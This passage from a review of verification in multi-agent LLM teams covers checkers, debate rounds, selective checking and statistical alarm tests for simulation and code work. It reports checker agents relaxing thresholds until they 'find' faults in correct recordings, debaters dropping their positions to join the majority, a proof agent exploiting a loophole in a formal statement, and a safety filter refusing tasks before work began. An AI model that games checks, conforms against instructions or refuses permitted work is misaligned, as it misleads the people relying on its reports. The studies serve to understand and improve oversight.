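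Maier's figures for text-only referees and for scripts come from different sets of papers, so they don't measure how much a given referee would gain from running code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) come closer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, where GPT-5 reviewed software changes with either only the changed lines or the whole repository and the ability to run code. With the repository and execution, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. But the experiment added both at once, and the journal editor's success suggests that a good part of the gain may come from seeing the rest of the code.

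### More rounds of review

Extra rounds of discussion have helped less when they brought no new evidence. In *Do Androids Question Electric Sheep?* (Ma, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 played five philosophers who answered questions about tables, read one another's answers and revised their own. The table compares the group's scores with those of DeepSeek-V3 answering directly.

| Test | Direct answer | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
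|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 58.0 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Database queries | 85.6 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| Claims in scientific articles | 83.3 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 74.6 | 73.0 | 30.9 | 59.8 |

One round beat the direct answer on three of the four tests, and no later round beat the first on any of them. Ma also noticed agents giving up their positions to join the majority, despite instructions to stay independent. This resembles the premature consensus that Pitre and colleagues found in failed debates, but Ma didn't count how often it happened. The scores come from one 2024 model and a particular set of prompts, so the size of the drop on the Wikipedia claims may not hold for newer models or other prompts.

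Repetition can also create false alarms when the checker runs real tests. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra looked for measurement faults in synthetic recordings of the noise inside an electric car. The team had a detector program for each of nine faults, such as signal dropout, but the detectors needed thresholds to decide what counted as a fault.

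Agents that were not given a list of thresholds chose their own. In the logs, when a pass found nothing, an agent would lower the thresholds and try again until faults appeared. On a clean recording, a team with documented detectors but no thresholds reported a fault in 8 of 10 runs. With the correct thresholds in a file, the team reported none in 10 runs, and the average run took about as long (105 seconds, compared with 106 without the thresholds). When the request added that a colleague was convinced the clean recording was corrupted, the team without thresholds reported a fault in 7 of 10 runs, and the team with thresholds again reported none.

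A third team had the detectors but not their documentation or thresholds. It gave false alarms on the same two questions in only 5 of 10 and 1 of 10 runs, respectively. Hildenbrand and colleagues suggest it may have picked better thresholds. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to other teams, but a checker that keeps relaxing its standard until it finds a problem will eventually report one in correct work.

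A calculation shows why the rule for combining rounds matters. Suppose each check catches half of all errors and flags 10% of correct work, and that five checks are independent. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.3, as in the earlier example:

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct work flagged | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Five checks, act on any alarm | 97% | 41% | 0.80 |
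| Five checks, act if at least three agree | 50% | 0.9% | 0.99 |

Acting on any single alarm suits a weak coder, whose work contains many errors to catch, while for a strong coder it is better to require agreement between reviews. But five reviews by the same model are far from independent, as Tian and Zhang found with identical critics, so a majority vote would remove fewer false alarms in practice than it would if the reviews were independent.

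### More reasoning before a verdict

The clearest evidence for longer reasoning comes from code review. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5.1-Codex could do while reviewing code, and tested it on faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a little reasoning, the model caught a large share of the serious faults. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms and made the model's confidence better match its chance of being right.

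For a strong coder, fewer false alarms may matter more than a few extra detections. When the reviewer had less time to reason, its detection rate fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. An agent team that reviews its own model's code may therefore need the longer reasoning more than human programmers do. The test covered only known faults, so it can't show whether any new faults that a longer review reports are real. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

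The case for longer reasoning is weaker outside code review. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models solving mathematics problems. The models often rechecked earlier steps, and about 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed the original step.

That figure alone doesn't show that the rechecks were wasted. If 90% of the steps were right, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them. The figure also includes any recheck that wrongly confirmed an error. Long and colleagues got better evidence by cutting some of the rechecks. They kept a record of past rechecks and whether each had found an error. When a model began a kind of recheck that had rarely found one, it received a short message to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens while accuracy stayed about the same, so a fair amount of the rechecking was unnecessary. Rechecks also made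 up a larger share of the models' reflection on easier problems, where they were less likely to be needed.

The terminal-agent study gives another reason not to judge a check by its length. It retrained three Qwen models on the work of a stronger model, GLM-5.2. One version of each model learned from GLM-5.2's complete runs, and the other learned only from GLM-5.2's checks and repairs of candidates the Qwen model had written. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both kinds of training raised the text generated per solved task from about 12,000 tokens to between 48,000 and 49,000. Success rose by 7.1 percentage points with the complete runs and by 11.6 with the checks and repairs. The two versions of the smallest model also wrote similar amounts, but their gains were 1.1 and 9.7 points, respectively. How the models had learned to use the extra tokens seems to have mattered more than how many they used.

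Reasoning can't reliably make up for contradictory information in the harness either. In a second experiment, Hildenbrand and colleagues left the correct thresholds in the file but put a corrupted set in the agent's memory. The instructions mentioned both sources equally. At normal reasoning effort, the agent used only the correct set in 25 of 30 runs, only the corrupted set in four, and both in one. At a higher effort, those counts were 17, two, and 11. Its scores didn't change by more than chance would explain. When the instructions named the correct file first, the agent used it in all 30 runs.

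Hildenbrand and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning can't repair a faulty harness is a little strong for these data. Scores at normal effort were already between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, which left little room for improvement. On the hardest task, locating every fault in 50 recordings, higher effort scored 0.99, the same as clearer instructions. With only ten runs per task, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, fixing the instructions was a more direct remedy, and it worked on all three tasks.

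These experiments support longer reasoning mainly for weeding out false alarms in software review, where the reviewer can inspect the surrounding code and run it. None of them varied the reasoning effort of a checker reviewing a physical simulation.

### Faster progress from newer models

A newer model may improve a check more than extra time does. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested 80 configurations of AI checkers on economics papers that evaluate public policies. Its benchmark, CRED, classifies the errors that such papers can contain and measures recall, the share of errors that a checker finds, which is the detection rate d in the one-round model.

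By February 2026 the best models found about five in six of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. Because these are different models, the rise doesn't show how much any one of them would gain from reasoning longer. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of finding 20% of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of models, most of them with open weights, were among the most cost-effective checkers.

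The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and long simulation projects probably often contain several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, only on an older model, Codex 5.5 at high effort, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. High recall alone doesn't show that a checker is accurate, because a checker that reported every possible error would have perfect recall.

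Near-perfect detection would also be of limited help to a strong coder. In the earlier example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.99 moves the break-even accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.94, because false alarms still break correct work. The checkers' confidence scores don't yet solve this problem. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found them too poorly calibrated to use in deciding when a paper can go without human review.

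## Deciding which results to check and which alarms to act on

An orchestrator rarely has the resources to check every result, and acting on every alarm can do harm. It has to choose which results to send to a checker and which of the checker's alarms to pass on to an agent that can change the work.

### Checking where the agents disagree

An obvious rule is to check the results that agents disagree about. Suppose five agents each judge whether the computed temperature of the rod is correct. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

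0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) ≈ 0.94

If five agents each judge whether a result is correct, and each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, only about one unanimous verdict in a thousand would be wrong. But if all five rely on the same specification for the diffusivity, the specification is right 80% of the time, and the agents make no other mistakes, they would always agree and be right only 80% of the time, as would a hundred agents relying on that specification.

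Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, analyses a mixture of these two cases. Nine workers each vote yes or no. Normally each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a bad source, makes every worker much more likely to be wrong. A check replaces the majority's verdict with the checker's, which is wrong 2% of the time. The paper computes the results exactly from these probabilities, without running any agents.

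Its formulas give the chance that the majority is wrong for each split of the vote. The columns differ only in how often each worker is wrong during a shared failure.

| Vote | Wrong majorities, workers 80% wrong in a shared failure | Wrong majorities, workers 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

At 80%, the closest votes are the most likely to be wrong, but at 90% the unanimous votes are, because a shared failure often leads all nine workers to the same wrong answer. Krishnamaneni compared several rules that used equal resources, each checking about a quarter of the cases. The next table shows the share of final verdicts that were wrong.

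| Rule | Workers 80% wrong | Workers 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random checks | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check 5–4 and 6–3 votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

A modest change in the severity of shared failures is enough to make checking close votes worse than checking at random. The best rule requires the error rates in advance, which a real orchestrator doesn't have. Krishnamaneni suggests estimating them from cases with trusted answers, sampled across all vote margins, and recording which sources the workers used. Until those estimates exist, it seems sensible to use some of the checks on unanimous results.

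The checker also needs its own evidence. If it is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case raises the error slightly, from 11.57% to 11.80%. The model assumes that every check uses the same resources, which is unrealistic in simulation, where a run on a finer grid can use far more than rereading the code.

### Work that went out without a review

Quesma, a software company, benchmarked a team of agents whose orchestrator decided when to ask for a review. The orchestrator, Claude Fable 5, planned and delegated, while Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 reviewed it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The team attempted 89 command-line tasks five times each. The orchestrator asked for a review in 76% of the runs, and 91% of those runs succeeded, compared with 43% of the rest.

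The data don't support Quesma's claim that the missing reviews caused the 48-point gap, or its suggestion that compulsory review would have made first place on the leaderboard achievable. As Quesma acknowledges, the orchestrator asked for reviews only when it considered the work finished, so runs that were going badly tended to go unreviewed. In another 15 runs, a safety filter refused the task before any work began. If all 15 count as unreviewed, excluding them raises that group's 43% to about 50%.

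The 91% also includes runs in which the reviewer approved correct work, and Quesma doesn't report how many errors the reviewer found. A better experiment would choose finished work at random for review and compare the final results.

### A running test with a limit on false alarms

Many checkers score each step instead of giving a plain verdict, so someone has to decide how low a score should count as an alarm. Over a long run, even a correct calculation has many chances to receive a low score. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) converts such scores into a running test with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

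After each step, the test compares how likely the scores so far would be in a run that fails and in a run that succeeds:

M = p(scores so far, if the run fails) / p(scores so far, if the run succeeds)

It raises an alarm if M ever passes a threshold. Nobody knows these two probabilities exactly, so a simple statistical model estimates g, the chance of success given the scores so far, from past runs. If s is the overall share of runs that succeed, then

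M = (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s)

Suppose 60% of all runs succeed, but only 20% of runs with scores like the current ones succeed. Then M = 4 × 1.5 = 6.

If M were exact, a threshold of 10 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, however long the run. Because M is an estimate, the method instead sets the threshold from a second set of past runs. It records the highest M that each successful run reached and sets the threshold near the top of those values, with a margin to allow for the small sample.

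The calibration data are therefore past runs with their scores and a label for whether the final answer was right, with no labels needed for individual steps. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful runs for the threshold alone, and a 5% limit at least 116. In their tests, a few hundred runs in total worked well. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so a team that changes its model or starts on a different kind of problem should calibrate again.

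With the limit set at 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of the failed runs and 31% of the successful ones on questions that require combining several documents. With the same nominal limit, the raw scores flagged 84% of the failed runs, but also 60% of the successful ones.

The savings from stopping flagged runs early were less impressive. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping used 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. That keeps 86% of the right answers, hardly better than skipping one question in six at random. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report is 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens. These experiments used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, which are well behind current models, and none involved a physical simulation.

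The guarantee limits the share of correct runs that the checker flags, but not the share of alarms that are false. The stronger coder in the one-round example is right 95% of the time. Even if the checker still catches 50% of its failures, acting on alarms about its work helps only if the false-alarm rate is below about 4.4%. A coder that good also produces only about 15 failures in 300 runs, which is little data for learning what a failing run looks like.

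### One agent proposes errors and another tries to dismiss them

The orchestrator can also have a second agent examine each complaint. In Tian and Zhang's experiment, such an agent endorsed 14 of 16 wrong diagnoses. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a more careful version of this idea in OSVerify, which they developed for mathematical proofs.

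OSVerify's proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. It is meant to flag anything that might be wrong, and many of its objections are mistaken or trivial. The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each proposed error. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold.

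In the rod example, a proposer might object that the middle should be at 60 °C. The validator would only have to decide whether that value applies after ten minutes, which is easier than searching the whole calculation for a mistake.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 reviews of the whole proof. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve reliably. They set the thresholds so that each method rejected at most 5% of the valid proofs. The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected with gpt-oss-120b.

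| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 reviews | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

On the research problems, OSVerify also beat voting at every equal token budget, so its advantage didn't come only from using more computation. If one candidate proof in ten were valid, an expert reading every proof that passed would read about seven for each valid one after voting, and about five after OSVerify.

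The false-alarm rate on new proofs could easily exceed the 5% limit. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the three tests contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the limit allows one or two wrong rejections in each. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring. E-valuator's method would need at least 116 valid proofs to guarantee the 5% limit.

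Like Tian and Zhang's dissenting agent, OSVerify's validator ran on the same language model as the proposer, so its usefulness didn't come from a different model. It was asked a neutral question about one specific claim instead of being told to disagree, and its verdict came from repeated judgements. Proofs may also suit this method better than simulations, because a proof contains most of the evidence needed to judge a complaint about it. To judge a complaint about the rod's diffusivity, the validator would have to look up outside data.

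OSVerify has been used with stronger models on real research. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in which 12 rounds of review by current Claude and GPT models found no error. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested corrections. Liu co-authored both OSVerify and that proof, and the notes don't include the number of false alarms OSVerify raised in such work.

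### When to stop trying

Even a true alarm may not be worth acting on repeatedly. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) had a team of Claude agents write proofs of 12 competition problems for Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The team solved ten, using 141 subagents and about $1,760 worth of tokens.

The orchestrator assigned at least 82 subagents to problem B5 and 91 to B6, with some counted in both. Many of them tried to overcome the same mathematical obstacle without a new approach. Baudart and colleagues suggest stopping when several agents fail at the same point. This could greatly reduce token use, because the team used roughly 800 million of its 1.9 billion tokens on A5 and B6, the two problems it never solved.

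The team solved B5 after 46 hours, including long pauses. A simple cap on attempts might have saved the tokens spent on B6, but it might also have prevented the proof of B5. A better rule would let the team continue only if the next attempt introduced something new, such as a different method or a corrected statement of the problem.

Problem A3 shows why the formal statement matters. The statement had a loophole that the team's first proof exploited. When the researchers asked for a repair, the agent worked for about nine hours on a strengthened version before concluding that the formulation was flawed. The researchers then pointed it to a different formulation, and it found a correct proof in about an hour.

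Quesma's results also show that longer runs cost more and failed more often. Runs with three to five hand-offs between agents succeeded 90% of the time at an average of $2.41, while runs with six or more succeeded 50% of the time at $9.51. Each success therefore cost about $2.70 in the shorter runs and $19 in the longer ones. Difficult tasks probably needed more hand-offs, so capping hand-offs would save money but might not raise the success rate. A cap would also cut off the half of the longer runs that eventually succeeded.

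### Paying for more attempts instead

The computation used by a checker could instead be used for more attempts by a single agent. Many studies don't test this alternative because they compare a team with a single answer from one agent, which gives the team more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of agent teams. A team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. Most of the nine studies were already sceptical of teams, so the proportion may be lower in the wider literature.

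The paper's own experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five debating agents answered 56.7% of a set of exam questions correctly, and a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. This result matters more to an orchestrator because debate had removed the disagreement that might have prompted a check.

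Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, gave a single agent and a team with a planner and critic the same number of model calls to improve their prompts. Afterward, on household tasks in a text-based game, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The result comes from a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

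More attempts help only if something can pick out a correct one. In Quesma's run, a single attempt solved 78% of the tasks, and at least one of five attempts solved 93%. Voting works for short answers, but two correct programs rarely look alike, so *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic instead. DeepSeek-V3 alone solved 25.3% of the scientific coding subproblems. After four rounds with a critic, it solved 32.6%, slightly more than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using about a quarter as many tokens.

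Adding a third agent to write tests lowered the score after four rounds from 62% to 54% on a smaller set of 50 subproblems. Most of the expected outputs in its tests were wrong, even though the agent chose each by a vote among five predictions. In one case all five predictions differed, so the winning answer had a single vote. The comparison may be unfair to the three-agent version, because the two-agent version appears to have used the benchmark's own tests to detect when its code had failed, which would have protected correct code from false alarms.

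A team's advantage also tends to shrink as models improve. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran older team designs on a newer model. On one set of programming problems, the team had raised ChatGPT's score from 67.0% to 87.7%, but it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's only from 90.2% to 93.2%. The gain was smaller partly because Gemini's score had less room to rise, but the team also removed a smaller share of the errors, about 31% instead of 63%. In some failures, the reviewing agents overloaded the coding agent with unnecessary special cases.

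Wang and colleagues' scores, Gao and colleagues' Gemini results, and the experiments with Llama and the 7-billion-parameter model all predate current models. The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), single agents and teams running on GPT-6.1 Sol designed power systems for eight regions. Their designs cost the same in five regions, and the teams' designs cost slightly more in the other three. But *SwarmBench* (2026) found that a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four tasks.

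The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured effects ranging from an 80.8% gain on financial questions that can be split into separate parts to a 70.0% loss on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Specifying, coding and running one simulation is more like the planning tasks, while running the same program for many different rods is more like the financial questions.

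Repeated sampling also cannot reduce the error below a floor set by failures common to all the samples, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows mathematically. If the rod's specification is wrong, for example, checking a table of material properties once helps more than any number of further attempts.
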